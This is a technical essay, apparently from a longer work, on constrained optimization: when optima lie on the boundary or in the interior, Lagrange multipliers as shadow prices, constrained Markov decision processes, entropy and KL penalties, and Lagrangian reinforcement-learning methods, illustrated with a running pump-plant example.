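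A guarantee for "almost all" problems is less reassuring when a problem has special structure, because people don't choose problems at random. De Carli Silva and Tunçel study the set of objectives for which a given vertex of the Max-Cut program is optimal. They show that strict complementarity holds for objectives in the interior of that set but almost always fails for those on its boundary. It can also fail because of an ordinary design choice, such as when an engineer sets a limit at exactly the level the objective already favors.

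When strict complementarity fails, numerical answers are harder to trust. *Strict complementarity in semidefinite programming, singularity degree* (Pataki, 2026) gives an example in which a 4 × 4 matrix satisfies every constraint and comes within a millionth of the best objective value, yet lies at least 0.17 from every optimal matrix. Pataki also generated many test problems without strict complementarity. In some with matrices no larger than 20 × 20, the distance from the computed answer to the true optimum was up to seven orders of magnitude larger than the constraint violation that the solver could measure. For linear programs the two errors are of the same order, so the plant's engineers don't face this problem with 3x + 2y.

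### The price of slack

Suppose the engineers lower the total-flow limit from 10 to 9.5. The best point for 3x + 2y moves to (6, 3.5), and the value falls from 26 to 25. The loss of 1 is the limit's multiplier, 2, times the change of 0.5. If they instead lower the limit on x from 6 to 5.5, the value falls to 25.5. That loss of 0.5 is the second limit's multiplier, 1, times the change of 0.5.

Stationarity explains the match. When the limits change a little, the best point moves by some step d, and the objective changes by

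∇f·d = λ₁∇g₁·d + … + λₘ∇gₘ·d.

Each ∇gᵢ·d is the change in the left side of constraint i. If the constraint stays active, this equals the change in its limit.

Economists call multipliers shadow prices. *Convex and Linear Optimization*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a firm with limited raw materials. Each material's multiplier is the most the firm would pay for one more unit of it, so a material the firm doesn't use up has a shadow price of zero. A shadow price also depends on the units of the limit. If the engineers write the total-flow rule as 2x + 2y ≤ 20, its multiplier drops from 2 to 1, although the plant hasn't changed.

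With a curved objective, a constraint's multiplier changes as its limit moves. For the peak at (7, 7), the total-flow multiplier of 4 predicts a loss of 2 when the limit drops to 9.5 and a gain of 2 when it rises to 10.5. The actual loss is 2.125, and the actual gain is 1.875. *Convex Optimization*, by Boyd, Vandenberghe and Nobel, shows that for convex problems, tightening a limit always loses at least as much as its multiplier predicts, and loosening it gains at most that much. With the peak at (8, 6), the multiplier for x ≤ 6 is zero, and loosening that limit gains nothing, but tightening it by δ loses 2δ².

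Surplus constraints can make prices ambiguous. Suppose the engineers add the rule 2x + y ≤ 16, whose edge passes through (6, 4) and which excludes no point of the region. Three constraints are now active at (6, 4), and there are many ways to balance (3, 2):

- Multipliers of 2 for total flow, 1 for x ≤ 6 and 0 for the new rule still work.
- So do 1, 0 and 1, and every mixture of these two lists.
- If only x ≤ 6 and the new rule share the load, their multipliers are −1 and 2, so one is negative even though the vertex is optimal.

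Tightening the total flow limit now has a different effect per unit than loosening it. Tightening it worsens the optimal value by 2 per unit, but loosening it improves the value by only 1 per unit, because the new rule restricts the gain. The new rule can also have a positive multiplier even though deleting it would not change the optimum. When more constraints are active at a point than are needed to determine it, a positive multiplier still proves that a constraint is active, but not that removing that constraint alone would improve the optimum.

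The same prices give the cost of keeping a margin. With 3x + 2y, staying 0.1 below the total-flow limit costs 0.2, and staying 0.01 below it costs 0.02. Near an interior peak, moving away is much cheaper. For a step of length ε in the direction of a unit vector w, Rockafellar's second-order expansion is

f(p + εw) ≈ f(p) + ε∇f(p)·w + (ε²/2) w·∇²f(p)w,

where ∇²f(p) is the matrix of second derivatives. At an interior peak the gradient is zero, so the loss is only on the order of ε². For the objective with its peak at (3, 4), it is exactly ε², which is 0.01 for a step of 0.1 and 0.0001 for a step of 0.01. At (5, 5), with the peak at (7, 7), the cost depends on the direction. A step of 0.1 along the edge costs 0.01, but opening a slack of 0.1 in the total flow costs about 0.4.

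Kuhn and Tucker discuss maximizing two goals, x and 2x − x², for nonnegative x. The second goal peaks at x = 1, so no other choice does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. They still exclude x = 1 from what they call proper solutions, because they consider it natural to accept a second-order loss for a first-order gain. For example, moving to x = 1.1 gains 0.1 on the first goal and loses 0.01 on the second.

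## Which objectives have their best point inside the set?

At an interior optimum every multiplier is zero, so the KKT conditions reduce to a zero gradient. Therefore, if a smooth objective has a nonzero gradient at every interior point, any optimum is on the boundary, even if the gradient is small.

### The zero-gradient test

Farina (2025) shows in *First-order optimality conditions* that a short enough step along the gradient from an interior point improves any differentiable objective unless the gradient there is zero. The same kind of step ruled out interior optima for linear objectives.

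The converse is false. When we maximize the squared distance from (3, 4), the gradient is zero at (3, 4) itself, which is the worst point. A point with zero gradient can also be neither a local minimum nor a local maximum. *Concave Programming*, a set of lecture notes, gives the example of maximizing (x − 1)³ subject to x ≤ 2. The slope is zero at x = 1, but the function increases on both sides of that point and reaches its maximum at x = 2.

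For objectives like these, Osborne lists the points with zero gradient, finds the best boundary point, and compares the objective's values at these points (*Necessary conditions for an interior optimum*, part of an online mathematics course for economists). This is easy for one variable on an interval, whose boundary has at most two points. With more variables, finding the best boundary point can be as hard as the original problem.

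When a concave objective is maximized over a convex set, the KKT conditions are sufficient for optimality, so an interior point with zero gradient is a maximum and doesn't have to be compared with other candidates.

Strict concavity adds only that no two points can tie for best. *Concave Programming* shows that if two different points were both optimal, a mixture of them would also be feasible and would score higher than either. This proof works whether the best point is inside the set or on its edge.

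### Falling returns minus a cost

Suppose the plant's objective is

f(x, y) = 4 ln(1 + x) − x + 5 ln(1 + y) − y.

Each liquid has diminishing returns, and each unit costs 1 to pump. The slope in x is 4/(1 + x) − 1, which is zero at x = 3, and the slope in y is 5/(1 + y) − 1, which is zero at y = 4. The objective is concave, so its best point is (3, 4), where it equals about 6.59, compared with 5.83 at (6, 4). The plant leaves 3 units of its total-flow limit unused because another unit of either liquid would cost more than it brings in.

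Falling returns alone would not have put the best point inside the set. Without the pumping cost, both slopes are positive everywhere, so the best point is on the edge x + y = 10, at about (4.33, 5.67). The table shows what happens as the cost per unit rises from zero.

| Cost per unit | Best point | Slack in x + y ≤ 10 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4.33, 5.67) | 0 | boundary |
| 0.5 | (4.33, 5.67) | 0 | boundary |
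| 0.75 | (4.33, 5.67) | 0 | boundary, with zero gradient |
| 1 | (3, 4) | 3 | interior |
| 2 | (1, 1.5) | 7.5 | interior |
| 4 | (0, 0.25) | 9.75 | boundary, at x = 0 |
| 5 | (0, 0) | 10 | boundary, at a vertex |

The optimum lies on the boundary if the cost is so low that the total-flow limit is active, or so high that a pump is switched off.

The threshold of 0.75 is the multiplier on the total-flow limit when pumping is free. *Concave Programming* explains why, using the example of a firm with limited supplies. If the firm pays a price equal to the multiplier for each unit it uses, it will choose the same plan even without the limit. At any higher price, it will use less than the limit allows.

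Replacing a limit with a price is less useful when the objective is linear. Suppose the plant's objective is 3x + 2y and the operator is charged the multipliers found earlier, 2 per unit of total flow and 1 per unit of x. The net objective is then 3x + 2y − 2(x + y) − x = 0 at every point, so the operator has no reason to prefer one point to another. If the charge on total flow is even slightly above 2, the best point is (0, 0).

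With a convex objective, the substitution fails altogether. *Concave Programming* gives the example of maximizing eˣ subject to x ≤ 1, where the multiplier is e. Subtracting the multiplier times x gives the net objective eˣ − ex, which is lowest at x = 1 and grows without bound as x increases from there.

### Targets

The quadratic objective −(x − a)² − (y − b)² has zero gradient only at its target (a, b), so its best point is in the interior of the feasible set exactly when the target is.

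Farina gives a general formula for the point on a flat constraint closest to a target. The target (7, 7) exceeds the plant's total-flow limit by 4, so the formula subtracts 2 from each flow, which gives the point (5, 5) we found earlier.

If the designer cares more about the second flow and uses −(x − 7)² − 4(y − 7)² instead, the best point moves along the edge to (3.8, 6.2). No positive weights would move it into the interior. For the target (3, 4), the weights make no difference, because the plant can meet both parts exactly.

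A target that was inside the set can end up outside it when a limit tightens. If the total-flow limit drops to 6, the best point for the target (3, 4) is (2.5, 3.5), on the new edge.

### Saturation

The saturating objective 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y) is strictly concave and never reaches its ceiling of 2. But its slopes, e^(−x) and e^(−y), are positive at every point, so it has no interior optimum. The best point is (5, 5), on the total-flow edge, where the limit's multiplier is e^(−5), or about 0.007.

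The gain per unit is very small. The objective is about 1.987 at (5, 5) and 1.963 at (4, 4), so keeping a slack of 2 would lower it by only 0.023. An exact optimizer still returns (5, 5), because nothing in the objective offsets that loss.

Whether the multiplier is small also depends on the units. Multiplying the objective by 1,000 raises the multiplier to 6.7, more than three times the total-flow multiplier for 3x + 2y, but doesn't change the optimal choice. A multiplier is informative when it can be compared with something, such as a cost in the same units.

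With a cost of c per unit of flow, the saturating objective peaks at x = y = ln(1/c), which is inside the region once c exceeds 0.007. A cost of 0.01 moves the plant to about (4.6, 4.6), with a slack of 0.8, and a cost of 0.05 moves it to about (3.0, 3.0), with a slack of 4. With the logarithmic benefits, the cost had to exceed 0.75 before the optimum left the edge. Saturation therefore greatly reduces the cost needed to bring the optimum inside, but some cost is still necessary.

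Enlarging the feasible set doesn't move the optimum into the interior either. If the engineers raise the limits so that the plant can just reach (10, 10), the multiplier falls to 0.00005, but the optimum is still on the boundary. In practice, rounding creates one exception. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, 1 − e^(−x) rounds to exactly 1 once x exceeds about 38, so the computed objective is flat beyond that point and behaves like a capped one.

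### Caps

The capped objective min(x, 3) + min(y, 4) increases with x up to 3 and with y up to 4. It reaches its maximum of 7 at every feasible point with x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 4. These points form a triangle with corners (3, 4), (6, 4) and (3, 7).

The triangle takes up about a tenth of the plant's region. Its side from (6, 4) to (3, 7) lies on the total-flow edge, and all its other points, including the corner (3, 4), are in the region's interior.

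The objective has a kink at (3, 4), so it has no gradient there. Blume's *Convex Programming* extends the zero-gradient test to kinked concave functions using subgradients. A subgradient at p is a vector s such that f(q) ≤ f(p) + s·(q − p) for every q, so it is the slope of a plane that touches the graph at p and is nowhere below it. If zero is a subgradient at p, then p is a global maximum. The subgradients of the capped objective at (3, 4) are all the pairs of numbers from 0 to 1, including (0, 0), so (3, 4) is a global maximum.

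The objective doesn't distinguish between the points of the triangle, so the outcome depends on how the optimizer breaks the tie.

| How the optimizer chooses | Where it ends | Slack in x + y ≤ 10 |
|---|---|---|
| least total flow among the best points | (3, 4) | 3 |
| most total flow among the best points | the side from (6, 4) to (3, 7) | 0 |
| following the gradient from (0, 0) | (3, 4) | 3 |
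| following the gradient from (6, 0) | (6, 4) | 0 |
| uniform random draw from the triangle | an interior point, with probability 1 | 1 on average |

An engineer could also rewrite the capped objective as a linear program with two extra variables. A solver that returns vertices would then end at one of the triangle's three corners, two of which are on the boundary.

Adding a very small term to the objective can also determine which point is best. Adding 0.001(x + y) puts the plant's best point on the total-flow edge, while subtracting it puts the best point at (3, 4). A designer who wants a capped objective to leave slack needs to include a term that favors slack, even if it is small.

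The plant must also be able to reach both caps. With min(x, 7) + min(y, 7), the plant cannot, so every best point is on the total-flow edge.

### Squashing the whole objective

Another way to bound an objective is to pass its value through a bounded increasing function. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Applying it to 3x + 2y gives an objective that never exceeds 1, but the best point is still (6, 4).

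Osborne gives the proof in *Optimization*. If f(q) ≤ f(p) for every feasible q, and g is increasing, then g(f(q)) ≤ g(f(p)) for every feasible q. Which choice is best depends only on how f orders the choices, and g preserves that order.

The gradient does get shorter, but its direction stays the same. By the chain rule, it is the old gradient multiplied by g′(f), the slope of g at the current value. At (6, 4), the logistic shrinks the two multipliers from 2 and 1 to about 10 trillionths and 5 trillionths, still in the ratio 2 to 1.

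In a footnote to *Consumer Theory*, Levin and Milgrom (2004) give an extreme case, in which they subtract the best attainable value from the objective and cube the result. For the plant, the new objective is (3x + 2y − 26)³, which ranks all choices as before. Its gradient is zero at the optimum, (6, 4), so both multipliers are zero, even though loosening either limit would still move the optimum. Subtracting 17 instead makes the gradient zero everywhere on the line 3x + 2y = 17, including at (3, 4), although no point on that line is optimal. An increasing transformation can therefore create zero gradients without changing how choices are ranked, so the zero-gradient test for an interior optimum is reliable only if one also checks concavity or compares values.

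### When squashing changes the choice

The proof assumes that each choice leads to one known value. If outcomes are uncertain and the optimizer maximizes an average, squashing can change which choice is best, because the average of the squashed values generally differs from the squashed average.

Suppose (3, 4) earns 17 every day, while (6, 4) earns 26 on nine days out of ten and nothing on the tenth, when it triggers an emergency shutdown. Average earnings are 17 at (3, 4) and 23.4 at (6, 4), so an optimizer that maximizes average earnings picks (6, 4). An optimizer that maximizes the average of the logistic of earnings picks (3, 4), where that average is almost exactly 1, compared with 0.95 at (6, 4). The logistic is close to 1 at both 17 and 26 but only 0.5 at zero, so the shutdowns lower the average more than the higher earnings raise it.

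A function that curves upward can have the opposite effect. If the shutdown happens on four days out of ten, average earnings at (6, 4) are 15.6, and (3, 4) is better. But (6, 4) is better if the objective is the average of the squared earnings, which is about 406 there and 289 at (3, 4). Only multiplying the objective by a positive constant and adding another constant leaves every comparison between risky options unchanged.

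A squashed objective can still have its best point on the boundary when prices are uncertain. Suppose the first liquid's price is 6 or 0 with equal probability and the second's is always 2. Average earnings are 3x + 2y, so the best point for them is (6, 4). If the plant instead maximizes the average of 1 − e^(−z/10), where z is its earnings, the best point is about (1.2, 8.8). The plant gives up most of the risky liquid, but the total-flow limit is still active because more of the second liquid raises earnings whatever the first one's price is. When some increase in flow raises earnings in every case, it also raises the average of any increasing function of earnings. Squashing can therefore move the best point inside the set only if extra flow lowers earnings in at least some cases.

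Squashing each term of an objective separately can also change the best point. Replacing 3x + 2y with (1 − e^(−3x)) + (1 − e^(−2y)) moves it from (6, 4) to about (4.1, 5.9). The new point is still on the total-flow edge because both terms keep rising as x and y increase.

In a problem with several goals, a choice is efficient if no other feasible choice does at least as well on every goal and better on one. Neussel and Stein (2025), in *On image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, study transformations of the goals that are smooth and have a smooth inverse. They prove that, under mild assumptions, such a transformation preserves the efficient choices in every problem only if it applies a separate increasing function to each goal, possibly after reordering the goals.

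If the plant's two goals are more x and more y, the efficient choices are the points on the edge from (6, 4) to (0, 10). Squashing each goal separately doesn't change which points are efficient, and any sum of increasing functions of x and y has its best point on this edge. If low total flow is added as a third goal, every feasible point becomes efficient, including those in the interior, because raising one flow without lowering the other raises the total.

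The order of operations matters for the same reason. Suppose the benefit is x + y and the cost is 0.05(x + y). If we subtract the cost and then squash the result, the plant's optimum stays on the total-flow edge. If we instead squash the two benefits separately, into 1 − e^(−x) and 1 − e^(−y), before subtracting the cost, the optimum is the interior point (3.0, 3.0).

### Budgets, bliss points and Inada conditions

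Economists have versions of these results, mostly about a consumer who divides a fixed budget among several goods. If both liquids cost 1 per unit and the consumer has 10 to spend, the budget constraint is the same as the plant's total-flow limit.

Preferences are locally non-satiated if, arbitrarily close to any bundle of goods, there is another bundle the consumer likes better. Levin and Milgrom prove that such a consumer spends the whole budget, a result known as Walras' law. If the chosen bundle left money unspent, the consumer could afford every bundle close enough to it. One of those would be better, so the chosen bundle would not be the best.

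This argument works like the gradient argument but doesn't need a gradient, so it also covers objectives with kinks. It also doesn't require more of every good to be better. For example, a consumer who likes the first good and dislikes the second still spends the whole budget on the first.

The linear, saturating and squashed objectives above are locally non-satiated. The capped objective is not, because points on its plateau have no better points nearby.

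A consumer whose preferences have a peak leaves money unspent only if the peak costs less than the budget. Economists call this peak a bliss point, the bundle a person would choose if money were no obstacle. Suppose two goods cost 1 each and a consumer's bliss point is (3, 4). With a budget of 10, the consumer spends 7 and keeps 3. With a budget of 6, the consumer can't afford the bliss point and spends everything.

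Levin and Milgrom use "interior" in a different sense. They draw a consumer who buys some of both goods and spends the entire budget, and they call this an interior solution, meaning that neither quantity is zero. In our terms, the point is on the boundary because the budget constraint is active.

The same ambiguity affects the Inada conditions, which are common in models of economic growth. *Essential Inputs and Unbounded Output* (Irmen and Maußner, 2014) states them for a production function with two inputs, capital and labor. The extra output from one more unit of an input must approach infinity as the amount of that input approaches zero, and must approach zero as the amount goes to infinity. Irmen and Maußner note that these conditions often guarantee an interior equilibrium, and that economists usually assume them for mathematical convenience.

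They also give the conditions a more intuitive meaning. For a production function with constant returns to scale (doubling both inputs doubles the output) and positive but falling marginal products, the Inada conditions hold exactly when output is zero if either input is zero and grows without bound as either input does.

The slopes of the objective √x + √y satisfy the Inada conditions. The slope in x, 1/(2√x), is infinite at zero, so at any finite price, a small enough amount of either liquid is worth more than it costs. The plant therefore never switches a pump off, whereas a pumping cost of 4 made it do so with the logarithmic objective. But the slope is positive at every x, so the best point is (5, 5) and the total-flow limit is active, with a multiplier of about 0.22.

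The condition at infinity matters once there is a cost, because it guarantees that any fixed cost per unit eventually exceeds the benefit of one more unit, so the objective has a peak. With √x + √y, a cost of c per unit puts the peak at x = y = 1/(4c²), which is inside the plant's region only if c is greater than 0.22.

Farina works through a machine learning problem with the same structure. The task is to choose probabilities xᵢ for n actions with values vᵢ to maximize the average value plus an entropy term, −Σ xᵢ ln xᵢ, which is larger when the probability is more spread out. The best xᵢ is proportional to e^(vᵢ), a rule called softmax. For two actions with values 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. The slope of the entropy term is infinite at xᵢ = 0, so every action gets some probability, but the probabilities must still add up to 1.

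### The shapes compared

In this table, "bounded" means that the objective has a finite ceiling over all nonnegative flows, including those outside the plant's region.

| Objective | Strictly concave | Bounded | Best point | Multiplier of x + y ≤ 10 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x + 2y | no | no | (6, 4) | 2 | boundary |
| logistic of 3x + 2y | no | yes | (6, 4) | about 10⁻¹¹ | boundary |
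| √x + √y | yes | no | (5, 5) | 0.22 | boundary |
| 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y) | yes | yes | (5, 5) | 0.007 | boundary |
| −(x − 7)² − (y − 7)² | yes | yes | (5, 5) | 4 | boundary |
| min(x, 3) + min(y, 4) | no | yes | any point of a triangle | 0 | depends on the tie-break |
| −(x − 3)² − (y − 4)² | yes | yes | (3, 4) | 0 | interior |
| 4 ln(1 + x) − x + 5 ln(1 + y) − y | yes | yes | (3, 4) | 0 | interior |
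| 2 − e^(−x) − e^(−y) − 0.05(x + y) | yes | yes | (3.0, 3.0) | 0 | interior |

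## What changes when the choice is a policy followed over time?

So far the plant's operator has chosen a pair of flow rates once and kept it. Under a policy, the operator chooses again at every step based on the plant's current state, and early choices affect which states come later. This case matters for the scheme Dalrymple and colleagues propose because their verifier approves or rejects whole policies. With the right variables, choosing a policy is still a linear program.

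### Reward and cost over time

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probability P(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a limit on cost. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, so the expected total reward is

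J(π) = E[r(s₀, a₀) + γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …].

Multiplying this total by 1 − γ turns it into a weighted average per step, R(π). The average cost C(π) is defined the same way, and the problem is to maximize R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

Neither average is a linear function of the policy's probabilities. Suppose a cool pump can run fast for an hour, earning 10, or slow, earning 6. Running fast leaves the pump hot, and a hot pump must run gently for an hour, earning 4, before it is cool again. A policy runs the pump fast with probability p whenever it is cool. If the pump starts cool and γ is 0.9, the average reward is (6 + 7.6p)/(1 + 0.9p). This is 6 at p = 0 and 7.16 at p = 1, but at p = 0.5 it is 6.76, whereas a linear function would give 6.58.

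The occupancy measure removes this curvature. It records how often each pair of state and action occurs, with the same discounting:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s and aₜ = a).

| Chance of running a cool pump fast | Cool, fast | Cool, slow | Hot | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.526 | 0 | 0.474 | 7.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.345 | 0.310 | 6.76 |
| 0.345 | 0.263 | 0.500 | 0.237 | 6.58 |

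The last row's occupancies and reward are exactly halfway between those of the first two rows. In general, R = Σ ρ(s, a)r(s, a) and C = Σ ρ(s, a)c(s, a) are both linear in ρ.

A list of numbers ρ(s, a) is the occupancy measure of some policy when none of them is negative and, for every state s′,

Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s, a)ρ(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The equation says that the time spent in a state equals the flow into it. Given such a list, we get the policy back by dividing: π(a|s) is ρ(s, a) divided by the total for state s. If that total is zero, the policy never reaches s, and *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that it can then do anything there.

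With finitely many states and actions, these conditions define a bounded convex set with flat sides. The cost limit cuts off part of this set and adds another flat side, so the problem is a linear program and some vertex is optimal. Without the cost limit, some optimal policy never randomizes. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) points out that with the limit, every optimal policy may have to randomize. This is because the cut creates new vertices. Each new vertex has at most one more positive entry than its policy has reachable states, so with one cost limit, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and between only two actions there.

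### When every optimum uses the full budget

Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a boundary theorem for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) with finitely many states and actions. If at least one policy satisfies the cost limit d, but every policy that would be optimal without the limit exceeds it, then every optimal policy under the limit has a cost of exactly d.

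The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an optimal policy has reward R* and a cost C* below d. Take any policy that is best without the limit, with reward R₀ and cost C₀. By assumption, C₀ > d.
2. R₀ must exceed R*. If they were equal, the first policy would also be best without the limit, and it satisfies the limit, which the assumption rules out.
3. Mix the two occupancy measures with weights 1 − t and t. Because the set of occupancy measures is convex, some policy produces this mixture.
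4. The mixture's reward is (1 − t)R* + tR₀, which exceeds R* for every t > 0.
5. Its cost is (1 − t)C* + tC₀, which stays within d as long as t is at most (d − C*)/(C₀ − C*). That bound is positive, so some feasible policy beats the supposed optimum.

Fan and colleagues also summarize the result more loosely, saying that the optimal policy lies on the boundary whenever the constraint is active at the optimum. That version is true by definition. The theorem adds a condition that someone can check before solving the constrained problem, by finding the best policies without the limit and seeing whether any satisfies it. If one does, it is also optimal with the limit, and it may leave slack.

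Step 4 requires only that the mixture's reward be at least the weighted average, so the argument also applies to concave objectives. With several cost limits, it still applies but shows only that at least one limit is active.

The theorem is about all stationary policies, which depend on the current state but not on the time. A neural network may be unable to represent the best of them. Fan and colleagues show that the result still holds when the network can reach the true constrained optimum, but they don't claim it for other cases.

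### Fast a third of the time

Now suppose the pump never gets hot, so there is only one state. Each hour, fast earns 10 at a cost of 4, and slow earns 6 at a cost of 1. The average cost may be at most 2. If the policy picks fast with probability p, then

R = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p and C = 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p.

Without a limit, the best policy is to always run fast. This costs 4, which exceeds the limit of 2, so the theorem applies. The limit requires 1 + 3p ≤ 2, so the best p is 1/3, and the plant earns 7.33 at a cost of exactly 2. Raising the limit to 5 would make always running fast feasible, with a slack of 1.

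The optimum reaches the limit here only if the operator can randomize. Of the two policies that don't randomize, only always slow is feasible, and it earns 6 with a slack of 1. The theorem does not cover an operator who refuses to randomize, because two isolated policies are not a convex set and step 3 of the proof requires mixing policies.

Raising the cost limit by one unit allows p to rise by 1/3, which adds 4/3 to the reward, so the limit's multiplier is 4/3. A policy with p = 1/4 has a slack of 0.25 and earns 7, which is 0.33 below the optimum, and using the slack closes that gap. Fan and colleagues prove a local version of this for policies with many parameters. If a small change raises both cost and reward, the optimizer can use part of the slack and gain reward in proportion. Where cost and reward don't rise together, leaving slack loses no reward.

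Being on the boundary guarantees less here than it did for the flow rates. At (6, 4) the total flow is 10 at every moment, whereas this policy costs 4 in some hours and 1 in others, and only the average is 2. If it draws a fresh random number each hour, about half of all 100-hour runs will average more than 2. Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, criticize expected-cost limits on similar grounds, because an average doesn't show whether the current action is leading toward a violation that later actions can't prevent. For example, a car that is still clear of an obstacle may already be going too fast to stop. Their method estimates the risk of future violations from each state. In a simulated emergency-braking problem, it stayed feasible from every state they evaluated and came within 1.05 percent of the optimum on average.

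### Entropy and KL penalties

Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward so that the policy keeps trying different actions. In the one-state case with several actions, the objective becomes

Σ πₐrₐ − τ Σ πₐ ln πₐ,

where τ > 0 is the temperature. The probabilities must add up to 1, and we can call the multiplier of that equation ν. Stationarity requires rₐ − τ(ln πₐ + 1) = ν for every action. Solving for πₐ gives a softmax policy, as in Farina's example but with a temperature,

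πₐ = e^(rₐ/τ) / Σ_b e^(r_b/τ).

The odds that the policy runs the pump fast rather than slow are e^(4/τ) to 1. At τ = 4 it chooses fast 73 percent of the time, which gives an average reward of 8.92 and an average cost of 3.19, so a cost limit of 3.5 has slack.

A cost limit of 2 still binds. With a multiplier λ on the cost, the same derivation gives probabilities proportional to e^((rₐ − λcₐ)/τ), and λ = 2.26 brings the cost down to 2, where p is again 1/3. Changing the temperature τ alone can't meet the limit. Raising τ gives more weight to the entropy bonus, which favors randomness, so p falls toward 1/2 but never below it, and even p = 1/2 costs 2.5.

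A KL penalty favors closeness to a chosen reference policy π′. It subtracts τ Σ πₐ ln(πₐ/π′ₐ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence times τ, and the best policy is then

πₐ ∝ π′ₐ e^(rₐ/τ).

Suppose the reference policy picks fast only 10 percent of the time. At temperature τ = 4, the best policy picks fast 23 percent of the time and has a cost of 1.70, so a limit of 2 does not bind. Below about τ = 2.66, the penalty is too weak to keep the cost under 2, and the limit binds again. A KL penalty therefore keeps the optimum strictly below the cost limit only if the reference policy picks fast rarely enough and the penalty is strong enough.

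With several states, the softmax formula holds in each state if we replace rₐ with the action's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, including entropy bonuses. The problem is then no longer concave in the policy's probabilities. *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization* (2021) avoids this difficulty by searching for the right multipliers instead, assuming that some policy satisfies every limit with slack. The entropy bonus is concave in the occupancy measure, so the boundary argument still holds. If the softmax policy exceeds the cost limit, every optimum uses the full budget.

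### Two different edges

A policy can lie on the boundary set by the cost limit, on the boundary of the probability simplex (the set of all lists of probabilities that add up to 1), or on both. It lies on the simplex's boundary when some action has probability zero. In the table, the KL penalty uses the reference above, and τ is 4 for both penalties.

| Objective | Cost limit | Chance of fast | Cost | On the edge of the simplex? | On the cost limit? |
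|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reward | 5 | 1 | 4 | yes | no |
| reward | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | no | yes |
| reward | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| reward + entropy | 3.5 | 0.73 | 3.19 | no | no |
| reward + entropy | 2 | 0.33 | 2 | no | yes |
| reward − KL | 2 | 0.23 | 1.70 | no | no |

With an entropy bonus, as in Farina's example, every action gets some probability, so the policy lies in the interior of the simplex. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) makes the same point with multipliers when it derives the KL form for occupancy measures. The formula makes every occupancy positive, so complementary slackness sets the multipliers of the nonnegativity constraints to zero. The exception is an action that the reference never takes, since the penalty for taking it is infinite. Positive probabilities don't determine whether the cost limit binds, so a paper that calls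 an entropy-regularized optimum "interior" may mean only that every action has some probability, much as economists call a consumer's choice interior when it includes some of every good.

### Full thrust or a gentle push

Engineers meet the same contrast in control problems, where they choose a quantity, such as a motor's thrust, at every moment. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, the best control u at each moment maximizes the immediate reward plus a term for the effect on the future. If the reward and the dynamics are both linear in u, the sum is a + σu, where a and σ change over time but don't depend on u. The best u is its upper limit when σ is positive and its lower limit when σ is negative. This is called bang-bang control because u jumps between its limits when σ changes sign. If the reward also includes −u²/2, the best control is u = σ, cut off at the limits, and it changes continuously.

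Suppose a cart must travel 100 meters in 25 seconds, starting and ending at rest, and can accelerate or brake by at most 1 meter per second squared.

- If fuel use is proportional to thrust, the best plan is full thrust for 5 seconds, coasting for 15 and full braking for 5. Forward thrust and braking are two controls here, and each is always either at zero or at its maximum.
- If the cost is the square of the thrust, the best plan starts at an acceleration of 0.96 and lowers it steadily to −0.96. It never reaches either limit.

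The quadratic cost alone does not guarantee slack. If the cart has only 22 seconds, the smooth plan would have to start at 1.24 times full thrust, so the best feasible plan includes a period of full thrust at the start and a period of full braking at the end. With 20 seconds, the only feasible plan is full thrust for the first half and full braking for the second.

Linear problems can also have intermediate solutions when σ stays at zero for a while. The one-state pump is an example. If cost has weight λ, the coefficient of p is 4 − 3λ, which is zero when λ equals the multiplier, 4/3. Fast and slow are then equally good, and only the cost limit determines that p is 1/3.

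### Where trained agents stop

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, usually without a known P, so it does not solve the linear program directly. A common approach replaces the limit with a penalty and has the agent maximize reward minus λ times cost. After each round, the algorithm raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers it if the cost was below. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls λ "a learned price of constraint violation" and warns that the policy breaks the limit if λ adjusts too slowly.

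The one-state pump shows why this is hard. Suppose the price λ starts at 0 and changes by 0.1 times the excess cost after each round, and the agent adopts the best policy for the current price. That policy is to always run fast if the price is below 4/3 and always run slow if it is above. The first seven rounds therefore all cost 4, twice the limit. The agent soon settles into a cycle of one fast round and two slow ones. The average cost over a cycle equals the limit of 2, but no single round costs 2. Real agents change their policies more gradually, so their costs swing less abruptly.

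Several recent methods are designed to reduce these swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback loop and adjusts λ with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *SGPC* (2026) steers updates toward a predicted safe set. Its costs mostly stayed below a limit of 25, while those of Lagrangian methods oscillated around it.

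Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, tested a penalty that starts before the agent reaches the limit. They trained simulated robots on four running tasks, with six random seeds each, and set each limit at half the cost of an agent trained without one. The unconstrained agent's cost was therefore twice the limit, so the condition of the boundary theorem probably held. The table gives the final costs of their method and a price-based baseline, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

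| Robot | Cost limit | Price-based baseline | Early penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 250 | 259.8 ± 40.1 | 239.5 ± 3.3 |
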